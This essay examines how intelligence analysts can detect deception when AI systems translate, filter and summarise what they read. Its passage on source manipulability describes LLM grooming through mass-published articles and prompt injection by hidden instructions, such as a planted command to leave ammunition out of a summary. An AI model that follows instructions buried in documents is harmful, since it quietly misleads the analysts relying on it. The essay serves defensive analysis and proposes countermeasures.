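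Large deceptions usually leak more than one clue. If five independent clues each have a 36% chance of reaching the analyst, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.64⁵, or 89%. But if all five concern ammunition and the filter does not search for ammunition, it will remove them all. Reading the ranked calls instead of the summary would raise the chance for a single clue from 36% to 72%, but the analyst would have to read 150 calls instead of one page.

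### What nobody has measured in public

None of the studies above measured how many clues to a deception planted in a body of intelligence reports reached an analyst. It is unclear whether anyone has published such a test. The nearest substitutes for intelligence reports are news articles, medical abstracts and film reviews, which are mostly written to be understood.

The closest material to intelligence reporting comes from cybersecurity. In *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence*, Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma (2025) had three models extract facts such as the attacker's name and methods from 350 real reports on hacking groups, averaging 3,009 words each. The models reached a precision of 0.76, so about a quarter of what they extracted was wrong. Earlier studies had reported 0.83 to 0.89, but on single sentences or short paragraphs. Real reports also mention other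 groups and older attacks, which the models confused with the attack in question. Precision doesn't measure what the models missed, so the result is only indirect evidence about lost clues.

*Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 74 studies and found that researchers had paid much more attention to collection and analysis than to verification. None of the studies' tests of AI agents (systems that choose their own tools and steps) included an adversary trying to mislead them. In Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, an undated research question, the intelligence staff of an American air force wing ask how to verify that model-written summaries are objective and traceable to their sources.

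There is also no recall figure for human clerks and linguists, so nobody can say whether the machines are worse.

### Searching for contradictions

Machines can compare far more material than people can. Checking every pair among 5,000 calls takes about 12.5 million comparisons, more than any team of analysts could make. At one second per comparison, a thousand copies of a program running at once would finish in about three and a half hours.

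The same models that gloss over conflicts between documents when writing can be good at finding them when that is their only task. Liu and colleagues gave Gemini-3.5-Flash 2,293 claims, each with a set of documents, and asked whether some documents supported the claim while others contradicted it. The model found 90% of the conflicts, and 98% of those it reported were real. Its true performance may be slightly better, since 28 of the 50 errors the researchers checked came from faulty labels in the test data.

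Telling a model about the conflicts also improved its answers. On a test of common misconceptions, Liu and colleagues had models answer from search results, look for conflicts behind their answers and then answer again. Where Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had detected a conflict, the second attempt corrected 37 of 50 wrong answers and made 5 of 171 right answers wrong. In one of those five, the model had correctly answered that only importing and selling chewing gum are illegal in Singapore, then changed its answer because several official-looking documents contradicted it. A deceiver who can place the same false claim in several respectable outlets could exploit this.

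The 98% would also fall sharply in real traffic, because contradictions are rare among real pairs of calls, while more than half of the test items contained one. The model wrongly reported a conflict in about 2.3% of the items that had none. At that rate, 12.5 million comparisons would produce more than 280,000 false alarms. Comparing only calls about the same unit in the same week makes the task manageable, since fifty such calls form 1,225 pairs and would give about 28 false alarms.

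Many of the test conflicts were also obvious, such as two different founding dates for a university. The sergeant's remark contradicts nothing in the other calls if none of them mentions ammunition. It is odd only compared with the army's normal behaviour, and Liu and colleagues did not test whether a model can notice that kind of departure. The software has to search the original calls for either kind of clue, because the filter or the summary may have removed the relevant remark.

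## Machine translation errors and how a deceiver can use them

An intelligence agency collects far more foreign-language speech and writing than its linguists can review, so analysts who don't know the language read machine translations and decide which items deserve a linguist's time. Martindale and Carpuat (2025), in *Improving MT-enabled Triage Performance with Multiple MT Outputs*, call this work scanning. The analyst labels each item as relevant or "nothing to report". Relevant items go to a human translator before anyone uses them in a report.

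When a bad translation makes a harmless call look important, a linguist wastes some time and finds the mistake. But an important call that the translation makes look harmless probably never reaches a linguist.

### Errors that matter for deception

Fluency is how well a translation reads, and adequacy is how much of the original meaning it keeps. An analyst who can't read the original can judge fluency directly but can only guess at adequacy. These errors matter most for deception:

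- Lost negation reverses the meaning. The Russian phrase *kaznit nelzya pomilovat* orders either an execution or a pardon, depending on where the comma goes, and transcription software has to guess where a speaker would have put it.
- Lost hedging turns hearsay into fact. The Turkish *tabur gelmiş* usually means that the battalion has arrived as far as the speaker has heard or can tell. "The battalion has arrived" leaves out the second half.
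- Names break up or turn into ordinary words. Martindale, Duh and Carpuat (2021), in *Machine Translation Believability*, give the example of a film called "Sputnik" that became "putnik".
- Ranks can share a word with units. The Arabic *liwa* can mean a major general or a brigade, so one visiting officer can become several thousand soldiers.
- Idioms come out literally. A Chinese expression for bragging can turn into "blowing a little more cow".
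- Irony disappears. If a hungry soldier calls the food marvellous, an accurate translation suggests that his unit is well supplied.
- Code words keep their innocent meaning. "Cargo 200" is a Russian military term for soldiers' bodies on their way home, but it looks like an entry on a delivery note.
- Dialects give the same word different meanings. *Mashi* means "okay" in Egyptian Arabic and "not" in Moroccan Arabic.
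- Fluent text can have little to do with the original. In 2017 Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man because Facebook had translated his "good morning" as "attack them". They had not asked an Arabic speaker to check it.

The software may translate every word of an ironic or coded message correctly and still mislead the analyst. More accurate software won't necessarily help, because the analyst needs to know how the particular people being translated use language.

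### Why people trust wrong translations

Marianna Martindale, a computational linguist who has worked for the American government, has done much of the research on how people react to such errors. In *Fluency Over Adequacy*, Martindale and Carpuat (2018) showed 89 American adults five machine translations of news passages and asked how much they trusted the system after each one. The fourth passage differed between groups. One group saw a good translation, another saw clumsy English, and a third saw fairly smooth English with the wrong meaning. After rating each machine translation, participants read a human translation of the same passage.

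The clumsy passage reduced average trust in the system from 3.50 to 2.31. The misleading one reduced it by only 0.21, which was not significantly different from the change in the group that saw a good translation. Participants didn't trust the misleading passage itself any less after reading the human version. Some may not have noticed that the two versions disagreed, and the researchers did not check whether they had understood the human one. This was a small pilot with one example of each error, and the participants had nothing at stake, so analysts might well be more careful.

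Fluent but wrong translations are rare. They made up 434 of the 43,911 segments (about 1%) in the 2016 translation contest that supplied the passages. But at that rate, 5,000 telephone calls of 20 sentences each would contain about 1,000 of them. Martindale's dissertation, *When Good MT Goes Bad*, found that early neural engines made these errors more often than the statistical engines they replaced. Improving an engine's overall quality, for example by adapting it to the subject, reduced the errors.

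The 2021 study measured believability, meaning how likely a reader thinks it is that a translation matches an original they can't read. Sixty-three professional translators rated machine translations of TED talks from Arabic, Farsi and Korean. They scored fluency and believability from the English alone, then scored adequacy after seeing the source. Between 19% and 26% of translations with below-average adequacy had above-average believability, depending on the language. Arabic had the highest share, although its engine had the most training data and the best overall quality score. A better engine may therefore make fewer but more convincing errors, though the researchers warn that the pattern could be peculiar to their data.

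Fluency mattered most for believability, but the translators also rejected fluent sentences that made no sense, such as "we need a human body. we should eat it."

That is sensible in everyday reading but risky when someone may be lying. A correct translation of an incongruity will often seem implausible, and an analyst who knows that the software makes mistakes can easily dismiss it. For example, an analyst who reads the sergeant's complaint about leaving ammunition behind may assume that the software mistranslated "bring". A mistranslation that fits the rest of the picture raises no such doubt. The believability study did not test this, but it would be another case of the explaining away that Heuer described.

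### Tests with working analysts

For their 2025 study, Martindale and Carpuat recruited 26 analysts from an American intelligence agency. All had at least three months' experience of this kind of triage and knew little or no Persian. They read 61 reader comments about the war in Ukraine or about Hezbollah and ISIS, taken from Iranian news sites. They decided whether each comment was relevant, whom it was about and whether it was favourable. Two Persian-language analysts supplied the correct answers.

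Twelve participants saw output from one neural engine, and fourteen saw output from two. Everyone did half the tasks with an extra translation from Motrans, a rule-based program that American agencies have used for years. Motrans translates from dictionaries, so its English is awkward but easy to trace back to the source. When a Persian word is ambiguous, it prints both meanings, as in "who/when".

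With one neural engine, analysts identified the subject correctly nearly 80% of the time and the attitude 70.5% of the time. Their accuracy on relevance fell between the two. Extra translations improved their judgments of relevance. The table shows the estimated effect on a hypothetical analyst whose starting odds of being right are 3 to 1.

| Translations shown | Odds of a correct relevance judgment | Share correct |
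|---|---|---|
| One neural engine | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| One neural engine and Motrans | 4.5 to 1 | 82% |
| Two neural engines and Motrans | 5.3 to 1 | 84% |
| Two neural engines | 6.8 to 1 | 87% |

Motrans also helped analysts identify whom a comment was about. None of the additions significantly improved their judgment of the comment's attitude, which depends on things like irony and negation that also matter in detecting deception.

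The gains may be smaller in real work. The researchers deliberately included comments that the first engine translated badly and the second engine or Motrans translated better, so the extra output could help more often than it would in ordinary traffic. But short informal comments are harder to translate than most documents, and analysts may do better on easier material. The accuracy figures also combine false alarms with missed items, and missed items are usually worse when the aim is to detect deception.

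### Translation in 2025 and 2026

The engines in these studies predate the current LLMs, which translate much better. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports on an annual contest that compared 60 systems. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the other models in 14 language pairs, while professional human translations reached the top group in only 6 of 15. *North Small Translate* (2026), from the AI company Cohere, describes an older contest test set as mostly "solved" by the best systems and the 2026 set as significantly harder.

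These results are less reassuring for intelligence work. Speech was the hardest material in the 2025 contest, probably because the transcripts contained errors, and even the best systems struggled with non-standard language. Intercepted calls combine both problems. The contest also didn't test translation into English, the direction American analysts need. It tested Persian only as a target language and scored those translations automatically.

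Low-resource languages, which have little text available for training, are another weak point. The 2025 contest added Bhojpuri, Maasai and Egyptian Arabic, partly filling a gap in earlier tests. Research in the *Proceedings of the Tenth Conference on Machine Translation* found that the choice of languages in multilingual test sets tends to make LLMs look better at low-resource languages than they are. The NSA's translation software probably handles some languages much better than others.

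Agencies would like software to flag bad translations. Quality estimation programs try to do this by scoring a translation without comparing it to a human one. They are now fairly good at ranking translation systems, and *CompactQE*, by Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues, found that even open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters rank them well. An agency could run models of that size on its own classified network.

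Finding one serious error in one passage is much harder. Martindale and Carpuat note that in the 2023 contest, the best programs for marking errors had F1 scores below 0.3, where 1 means finding every error with no false alarms. Newer programs are probably better, but most published results concern rankings. In *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026), an LLM judge scored 26,885 translations. An extra checking step changed 10% of the scores, yet no two systems swapped places in the ranking. A judge can therefore rank systems consistently and still be unreliable on the one sentence an analyst cares about.

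Automatic scores can also favour the wrong system. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) cautions that the 2025 contest's automatic ranking might favour systems that use quality scores to choose among their own drafts. One system, Shy-hunyuan-MT, came first in that ranking for all but one language pair, but human judges rated it well below the best. The Cohere team had an LLM score adequacy and fluency separately and averaged the two. This is reasonable for comparing systems, but a fluent translation with the wrong meaning would get a middling score instead of failing. *How Small Can You Go?* addresses the more relevant task of detecting errors that change the meaning, though only from English into German.

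### Accidents and deliberate deception

Accidental translation errors are well documented. They can create a false anomaly, as when an idiom comes out as nonsense, or erase a real one, as when the engine drops "behind" from the sergeant's complaint. Most innocent errors are scattered, but a translation engine can make the same mistake every time. If it always translates *liwa*, which can also mean "major general", as "brigade", every visit by a major general looks like a troop movement. Intercepts and news reports translated by the same engine will then appear to confirm each other. Checking a report through a second channel therefore works only if the translation is independent too.

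An adversary could also write a text so that its machine translation into English misleads while the original looks ordinary. The evidence for this risk is much weaker. Laboratory research has shown that deliberate changes to a text can make translation engines fail, so such an attack is technically plausible. However, the studies of trust and triage above dealt only with accidental errors, and it is unclear whether any state has tried this against intelligence analysts.

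A deceiver may not need to know anything about machine translation. A plain lie in standard language will usually translate well, whereas genuine talk between soldiers in dialect will not, so the planted message reads better than the real ones and analysts will probably trust it more. Denial doesn't require any knowledge of machine translation either. People who suspect someone is listening already use code words, and the US Marines sent messages in Navajo during the Second World War so that Japanese listeners could not understand them.

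Martindale and colleagues also mention the possibility of a translation engine built to hide its errors behind believable English. That would be a reason to be careful about who supplies the software.

### Safeguards

Adding a second translation engine is the best-supported safeguard and costs little. Martindale and Carpuat recommend showing two translations side by side wherever analysts do this triage, ideally from engines with different designs or training data, which are less likely to fabricate the same content. Disagreement between the two is a useful warning, but agreement is less informative because both engines may translate "cargo 200" literally. In the study, a second engine made analysts more confident without significantly improving their judgment of attitude, although confident analysts were still more often right. Martindale and Carpuat also suggest asking one LLM for several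 translations, which would be simpler, but the model might mistranslate a dialect word the same way each time.

Back-translation turns the English output back into the original language so that software can compare it with the source. It would probably catch the lost hedge in *tabur gelmiş*, because "the battalion has arrived" normally goes back into Turkish as *tabur geldi*, which doesn't suggest hearsay. But it can miss the error with *liwa*. If the engine wrongly chooses "brigade", back-translation can produce *liwa* again, which matches the source perfectly. Back-translation can also add errors that cast doubt on a good translation. Researchers at the University of Maryland studied English-to-Chinese translations used in emergency rooms and found that neither an AI quality monitor nor more manual checks fully overcame the errors. Combining the two looked more promising.

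Showing the original beside the translation is of limited help to analysts who can't read it, but they can still look up a word, see whether the same name recurs, or notice that three words of Persian have become two sentences of English. Motrans makes this easier because each English word comes from an identifiable Persian one, and six of the analysts in the study said they used it to spot keywords. The original also lets a linguist check a doubtful phrase without searching for the source.

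The strongest safeguard is for a linguist to check every passage that supports a key judgment. Martindale and Carpuat support the existing practice of not reporting from machine translation until someone who knows the language has verified it. For speech, the linguist should work from the recording, since the transcript may already be wrong. The contest organizers similarly had Czech transcripts corrected against the original videos before people translated them. It would also help if linguists translated the passage before the machine's version could influence them. Linguists make mistakes too, but they can listen again and recognize a joke or a regional accent.

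This check protects against false anomalies much better than against erased ones, because linguists see only what the analyst passes on. An agency could also give them a random sample of the rejected items. Suppose, for illustration, that analysts reject 4,000 calls and that mistranslation has hidden something important in 80 of them. If linguists check 200 of the rejected calls, they have about a 98% chance of finding at least one of the 80, and on average they will find four. The agency would learn that its triage is losing important calls and could look for a pattern in the errors, such as a dialect that the engine handles badly. But if only one rejected call contains the clue, the sample has a 5% chance of including it.

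## Deception checklists applied to machine-processed sources

A linguist can establish what a source said by checking the translation, but the analyst still has to decide whether an adversary wanted the intelligence service to hear it. A deception checklist is meant to help with that decision.

### The standard questions

The standard checklist comes from Randolph Pherson, a former intelligence analyst who later wrote a textbook on structured techniques with Heuer. The Mind Collection's *Deception Detection*, a blog post that tries the method on the science-fiction film *Interstellar*, goes through it in full. It has four groups of questions:

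- Motive, opportunity and means (MOM): What would the adversary gain from a deception? Which channels could it use, and could it produce convincing material? What would it suffer if the deception came to light? Would it have to give away real secrets to seem credible? Can it find out whether the deception is working?
- Past opposition practices (POP): Has this adversary deceived anyone before, and does the present case fit the pattern? If not, is there another precedent, or have circumstances changed enough to explain a new method?
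- Manipulability of sources (MOSES): How good is the source's record, and why does the service consider it reliable? Does it have direct access to the information? Could the adversary control or influence it?
- Evaluation of evidence (EVE): How accurate is the reporting? Has anyone checked the whole chain behind it? Does the critical evidence hold up? Do other kinds of source confirm it or conflict with it? Is anything missing that ought to be there?

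Pherson's method starts with warning signs that justify going through the list. Analysts should worry if the adversary has a record of deception, if information arrives when a lot is at stake, if a decision rests on a single piece of information, or if the adversary can see how its target reacts.

The Defense Intelligence Agency's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2008) recommends a more routine approach. It was written as a companion to the CIA's primer of the same name, which groups several checks on evidence under information quality. The DIA primer distinguishes the source, the information, its relevance and possible deception, but recommends that analysts consider them together. It warns that agencies too often leave deception to a separate review. It advises analysts to check sources during their first full reading, because any delay gives bias time to form, and again after the first draft if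 they can.

The DIA's approach is better suited to machine summaries because these summaries can hide the warning signs. For example, if a summary cites six documents that all repeat one report, an analyst can't tell that the judgment depends on that report alone.

### Motive, opportunity and means

Analysts can usually answer the question about motive from a summary, since it depends on what they know about the adversary. They can also estimate what the adversary would lose if the deception were exposed. But they need the original and a record of how it reached them to identify the channel. Heuer listed officials' statements, leaks to journalists, double agents and false signals sent to technical sensors as possible channels. A summary may introduce information from any of these with only "reports indicate".

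Assessing a source's means used to be more informative, because a fabricator working alone could rarely produce convincing photographs or documents. Good forgeries therefore suggested that an intelligence service was helping. Mulligan (2026), in *Espionage in Our AI Future*, argues that generative AI gives every fabricator this ability. An agent who has lost his access but wants to keep his salary can give a model his colleagues' names, his organization's structure and his own past reports, and ask for a plausible new report. Mulligan, a former CIA case officer, describes what is possible and gives no count of actual cases. If he is right, consistency with an agent's earlier reporting is weaker evidence that a new report is genuine than it once was, because the agent can tell the model to make the reports consistent.

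Analysts assessing feedback also need to ask whether the adversary can rehearse against the machine. A deceiver once had to wait for troops to move or for a double agent to report back to learn whether a deception was working. Now it can put an article it plans to plant into a copy of an openly available search system, ask the questions an analyst would ask, and rewrite the article until it ranks first. It can't reproduce a classified system exactly, but a similar one may be good enough.

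### Past opposition practices

An LLM can quickly find old cases in the adversary's history, although it will probably find the famous ones more easily than the failures that nobody wrote about. An analyst will find it harder to judge from a summary whether the present case fits the pattern. Egypt's exercises in 1973 were significant because they kept happening, so an analyst needs the dates, units and sequence of earlier moves, which a summary of this week's traffic leaves out.

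Analysts should also ask whether the adversary has tried to deceive machines before. Such deception has a short history, so a clean record is weak evidence that the adversary isn't attempting it now. In the *Interstellar* example, an astronaut with an excellent reputation sends false data from an uninhabitable planet because he wants to be rescued. Nothing in his past suggested he would do this, so the useful question was whether his circumstances had changed.

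### Manipulability of sources

The original questions about sources require a name or number for each source and some account of how it got the information. The DIA notes that an excellent source may knowingly pass on something third- or fourth-hand. If a summary calls him "a reliable source" but omits how he got the information, the analyst will judge a rumour by the source's reliability.

Analysts should also check the machine, because an adversary can now influence what they read without controlling any human source. They should ask whether the adversary can publish in the sources the machine collects from, whether the adversary knows what the machine ranks highly, and whether the adversary can insert text that the model will treat as an instruction.

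A deceiver can easily publish false material where a system will find it if the system collects from the open web. Planting false information in intercepted calls takes more effort, but officers who know that someone is listening can read from a script. Anyone who wants a document to rank highly can read the research described earlier on which documents search systems favour. Palmieri and colleagues also cite research on poisoning the databases of linked facts that some cybersecurity tools use. A false entry in such a database could affect many later answers.

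The best-documented attempt to reach language models may be the Pravda network, a large group of websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin channels in dozens of languages. The American Sunlight Project, a nonprofit that studies disinformation, estimated in February 2025 that the network published at least 3.6 million articles a year. The sites were awkward for people to use, and the nonprofit suggested that they might be there for machines to collect, which it called "LLM grooming".

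Researchers disagree about whether grooming chatbots works. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in about a third of their answers and debunked them in nearly half. Some of the prompts assumed the claim was true or were written as if by a user who wanted to spread it. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), Alyukov and colleagues tested four chatbots with their own prompts and found that only 5% of answers repeated disinformation. About another 8% referred to the network's sites, and most of those warned that the source was doubtful. The researchers concluded that the sites turned up mainly where reputable information was scarce, so there was little evidence of successful grooming.

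The studies used different prompts and different chatbots, so their percentages aren't directly comparable. Alyukov and colleagues' explanation seems more plausible for ordinary use, but it offers intelligence analysts little reassurance. They often ask about a barracks or a minor official that hardly anyone has written about, so a deceiver could supply most of the available material with a few articles. Neither study tested an intelligence agency's own system.

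Unlike planted articles, which mislead an LLM through their claims, injected instructions are commands placed in a document for the LLM to follow. These commands can work because the LLM receives the analyst's request and the collected documents together as text. Developers train models to follow the request and ignore commands in the documents, but no known method guarantees that they will. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei found 17 research papers containing hidden instructions to AI reviewers, such as to give only positive reviews. Some of the instructions were in white text on a white background.

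A deceiver could similarly hide an instruction to leave out any mention of ammunition. The summary would then omit the clue without containing anything false. Opening the original page might not expose the trick, because the hidden text is invisible on the screen. The analyst or a technician has to inspect the text that the software extracted. They can also run the summary again without the suspect document to see whether missing details return.

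DefenseScoop's *Too much data, too few analysts*, an article sponsored by the contractor GDIT, suggests asking who paid for the model, who trained it and on what data. It also proposes testing models on past events such as the Cuban Missile Crisis. That would be a weak test, since most models' training data includes how the crisis ended. An agency would learn more by planting false documents in its own test collection.

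### Evaluation of evidence

A summary with citations looks as if someone has already evaluated the evidence. In the earlier example of circular reporting, a news agency and a spokesman both repeated an obscure website's claim about a brigade. A summary could cite both, and each link would work and support the sentence. The citations would make the claim more convincing because they would present repetitions of one source as independent evidence.

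A citation shows where the model found a claim. To find out where the claim began, the analyst has to open the cited pages, follow their references, compare publication times and look for shared mistakes. If the earliest version is anonymous, the analyst has one unverified source, however many pages repeat the claim.

AI-written reports can add another loop. If an agency stores a model's summary in the same database as its source reports, a later search may return the summary as new evidence. The chatbot's mistake about the Chinese ship went out in the standard format of an intelligence report, so a later search could easily have returned it as separate confirmation of the same claim. Agencies should mark machine-written text in their databases and exclude it from source counts.

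Models also invent claims. Palmieri and colleagues found only one open-source intelligence system whose developers had measured the end-to-end rate of invented claims, which they reported as 4% under favourable conditions that others can't reproduce. The only reliable way to check a critical sentence is to read the source passage behind it.

The DIA's questions about intercepts are a good guide to what else analysts need from the original. Analysts should find out whether they have a complete transcript or a processed summary, whether the passage came from a much longer conversation, whether the collectors missed part of the traffic, and who translated the passage. The DIA wrote these questions for human processing, but they apply equally well to processing by software.

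Analysts can't judge from a summary whether missing information is significant. The adversary may have hidden it, the sensors may not have been positioned to collect it, or the filter may have removed it. Adding a checklist question about what the machine searched and what it rejected helps to separate these possibilities. The answer should include the number of items collected and the number that passed each filter. If nobody searched the rejected items for ammunition, a summary that doesn't mention ammunition is no evidence either way.

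### A filled-in checklist

Suppose a service is planning reconnaissance flights near a port called Karsa, and an analyst receives this invented summary:

> The air-defence battery at Karsa left for repairs on 9 May and will not return before July. A regional news site, a shipping newsletter and an intercepted call between two officers confirm the move. Residents have noticed no radar activity since.

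The stakes and the timing are enough to justify using the checklist.

| Question | Answer | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Does the adversary have a motive? (MOM) | Yes. It could lure aircraft within range of hidden missiles. | Advise planners to treat the battery as present for now. |
| Could it see whether the deception worked? (MOM) | Yes. Its other radars would detect the flights. | Don't change the flight routes while checking. |
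| Does this fit past practice? (POP) | Unknown. The summary covers only May. | Get the dates of the battery's earlier moves and repairs. |
| Do the officers have direct access? (MOSES) | Unknown. The summary doesn't identify them. | Have a linguist listen to the recording. |
| Could the adversary publish into the collection? (MOSES, new) | Yes, through the news site. | Find the first version of the story and check the site's record. |
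| Could the documents contain hidden instructions? (MOSES, new) | Unknown. | Inspect the extracted text and rerun the summary without the news site. |
| Do independent sources agree? (EVE) | There appear to be three. | Trace each one to its origin. |
| Is the radar silence reliable? (EVE) | Doubtful. Residents can't hear a radar. | Ask whether a receiver has been listening since 9 May. |
| Is anything missing? (EVE) | Yes. Nobody has seen the battery on the road or at a depot. | Request satellite images of the port and the repair depot. |

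Suppose that the newsletter copied the news site, and that on the recording one officer tells the other he has heard the battery is going away for repairs. The three confirmations are then only one website and a rumour. That still doesn't show deception, since local rumours are often true and newsletters routinely copy other sources.

If the images show the launchers at the repair depot, the story was probably right and the analyst can drop the suspicion. If they show the launchers under camouflage nets two kilometres from the port, the service has good evidence of deception. If cloud covers both places, the question stays open and the planners should keep assuming that the battery is there.

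### Whether checklists improve detection

It is unclear whether this checklist helps analysts detect more deceptions. Heuer and Pherson's textbook, excerpted in *Notes on Structured Analytic Techniques for Intelligence Analysis* (2021), claims that structured techniques combined with expert judgment can significantly reduce the risk of error, but this general claim is not a test of the checklist's questions. Reid and Black, in *Toward a holistic model of deception* (2020), observe that military research has concentrated on planning deceptions and neglected detecting them. Their own model, which overlaps with much of the checklist, came from interviews with 19 specialists, which can show that experts find a list sensible but not that it works.

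Plausible methods of detecting deception sometimes fail. Voice stress analysis, for example, is supposed to reveal lies through tiny tremors in the voice. According to a National Academies account, researchers who reviewed two dozen studies spanning 30 years found that it generally did no better than chance.

Auditing offers a closer comparison, because auditors have long used lists of warning signs for fraud, and studies of those lists are discouraging. In *The Efficacy of a Red Flags Questionnaire for Assessing the Possibility of Fraud* (1989), Karen Pincus gave auditors a case either with or without fraud, and gave some of them a questionnaire. Those who used it considered a wider and more uniform set of signs, but in the fraud case, the auditors without it did better. In *The Effectiveness of Alternative Risk Assessment and Program Planning Tools in a Fraud Setting* (2004), Asare and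 Wright also found that auditors with a standard checklist rated the risk of fraud lower than those without one.

One possible reason is that a long list produces many reassuring answers, which dilute the few alarming ones. Auditors may also stop looking for signs that aren't on the list. These were paper exercises, and intelligence analysts may behave differently. Still, the results are a reason to use the checklist to decide what to investigate rather than to produce a score. The prompt described earlier, about management's goals, did help auditors, so a few questions that link a clue to a motive may work better than a long form.

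### Suspicion of everything

A common objection is that the checklist makes analysts see deception everywhere. Shaping Tomorrow, a foresight organization, lists this among the technique's disadvantages. The objection is strongest against MOM, because most adversaries have a motive, a channel and the means most of the time, whether or not they are lying.

Those answers should count for little, as a calculation with illustrative numbers shows. Suppose that 1% of summaries convey a deception, and that each of the three conditions holds in 95% of deceptive cases and 90% of honest ones. If the answers are independent, three "yes" answers raise the chance of deception from 1% to only about 1.2%. If the analyst then discovers that supposedly separate reports have a single hidden origin, which happens in 40% of deceptive cases and 5% of honest ones, the chance rises to about 9%. That is enough to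 justify more checking but far from proof.

MOM is more useful for ruling deception out than for finding grounds to suspect it. If the adversary couldn't have reached the channel or produced the material, the analyst can drop deception as an explanation.

Too little suspicion is also a danger. *The tangled webs we weave*, a study of chief executives and the financial analysts who assess their companies, found that analysts tended to favour deceptive executives, and that high-status analysts did so most. Deception worked less well on analysts who had encountered it repeatedly. Stock recommendations differ greatly from military intelligence, but the finding suggests that expertise alone doesn't make analysts suspicious enough.

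Analysts can guard against excessive suspicion by writing down innocent explanations before deceptive ones. *False Flag Analysis*, an online guide to identifying hackers, recommends this order and warns against treating every inconsistency as deception. For Karsa, the analyst would first write that the battery really had broken down, and that a launcher at the repair depot would support this. Having to name an observation that could clear the adversary makes the analyst less likely to grow more suspicious without new evidence.

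## Analysis of competing hypotheses: the method, its test record and machine-selected evidence

A checklist can give an analyst grounds to suspect deception, but the analyst still has to weigh that suspicion against innocent explanations. Heuer devised analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) at the CIA in the 1970s for difficult choices of this kind. He described it in a chapter of the same name in his 1999 book *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*. He thought analysts usually start with the explanation that seems most likely, find evidence that supports it and stop there. Much of that evidence may fit other explanations just as well, but an analyst who considers only one is unlikely to notice.

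### Heuer's steps and scoring

ACH has eight steps:

1. List the possible hypotheses, preferably with colleagues who see the problem differently.
2. List the evidence and arguments for and against each hypothesis, including assumptions and anything that ought to be visible but isn't.
3. Draw a matrix with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. Take one item at a time and mark whether it is consistent or inconsistent with each hypothesis.
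4. Reword the hypotheses if necessary, and delete evidence that doesn't help to tell them apart.
5. Take one hypothesis at a time and try to disprove it.
6. Check how much the conclusion depends on a few items, and whether those could be wrong or planted.
7. Report how likely all the hypotheses are, including the unlikely ones.
8. Name future events that would suggest the conclusion is wrong.

Heuer thought analysts were most likely to overlook or misunderstand the third step. Its purpose is to find diagnostic evidence, meaning evidence that helps tell the hypotheses apart. A high temperature, for example, shows a doctor that a patient is ill but does little to identify the illness. Heuer illustrates the step with invented evidence about whether Iraq would retaliate after American forces bombed its intelligence headquarters in 1993. Saddam Hussein's public statement fits every hypothesis,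 because he might promise one thing and do another. Longer or more frequent radio broadcasts to Iraqi agents are diagnostic, because they are more likely if Iraq is planning something.

Heuer told analysts to rank hypotheses by the evidence against them. He argued that anyone can compile a long list of evidence that fits a reasonable hypothesis, whereas one solid contradiction may be enough to reject it. The rule is especially appealing when deception is possible, because a deceiver can produce plenty of evidence for a false story, and an analyst who counts supporting items may then favor that story.

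Heuer let analysts choose their own notation. The version described in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) uses a scale from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent), but the analyst adds up only the negative scores. The hypothesis with the total closest to zero ranks first.

Counting only the evidence against each hypothesis can rank a poorly supported hypothesis above a well-supported one. In an example from Mandel and colleagues, hypothesis A scores 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2 on five items, while hypothesis B scores 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1. B wins by −1 to −2 because only negative scores count, although four items strongly support A and only one weakly supports B. Mandel and colleagues suspect that the rule misapplies the philosopher Karl Popper's ideas about disproof. One black swan disproves the claim that all swans are white, but intelligence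 evidence is rarely so conclusive. For example, an army that is withdrawing may still send a field hospital forward for an exercise.

Heuer knew that the count was crude. He called it a rough ranking and wrote that analysts, not the matrix, must make the decision.

### The Bayesian form

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities, uses evidence on both sides. For two hypotheses, it is easiest to write in odds:

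P(H2 | E) ÷ P(H1 | E) = [P(H2) ÷ P(H1)] × [P(E | H2) ÷ P(E | H1)]

The left side is the odds of H2 against H1 after seeing the evidence E. The first bracket is the prior odds, or the odds before seeing E. The second is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as likely E is if H2 is true as if H1 is true. If there are several items of evidence, the analyst can multiply their likelihood ratios together, provided the items are independent under each hypothesis.

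Suppose a state announces that a brigade is leaving the border. H1 is that the withdrawal is real, and H2 is that the state is feigning it to hide an attack. The state has usually kept such promises, so the analyst starts by giving H2 a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9. There are three new items, and all the numbers are illustrative:

- The announcement is equally likely under both hypotheses, so its ratio is 1.
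- A field hospital has moved towards the border. This is ten times likelier under H2, because armies want hospitals near the places where they expect casualties.
- The brigade has cancelled leave, which is three times likelier under H2.

The odds are now:

(1 ÷ 9) × 1 × 10 × 3 = 30 ÷ 9

That makes the chance of a feigned withdrawal about 77%.

To score the same case with ACH, the analyst gives the hospital −2 and the cancelled leave −1 under H1. The announcement fits both hypotheses. Heuer also wanted assumptions in the matrix, so the state's record of keeping its promises gets its own row, with −1 under H2. The table shows what happens if a machine summary omits some of the new items and the analyst infers nothing from their absence.

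| New items in the summary | Odds of H2 to H1 | Chance of a feigned withdrawal | ACH total for H1 (real) | ACH total for H2 (feigned) | ACH favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement, hospital, leave | 30 to 9 | 77% | −3 | −1 | Feigned |
| Announcement, leave | 3 to 9 | 25% | −1 | −1 | Neither |
| Announcement only | 1 to 9 | 10% | 0 | −1 | Real |

Losing two items reverses the conclusion under either method, even though the analyst applies both correctly. In the middle row, the ACH count is tied because it gives the state's record and the cancelled leave equal weight, whereas the Bayesian calculation gives the record more.

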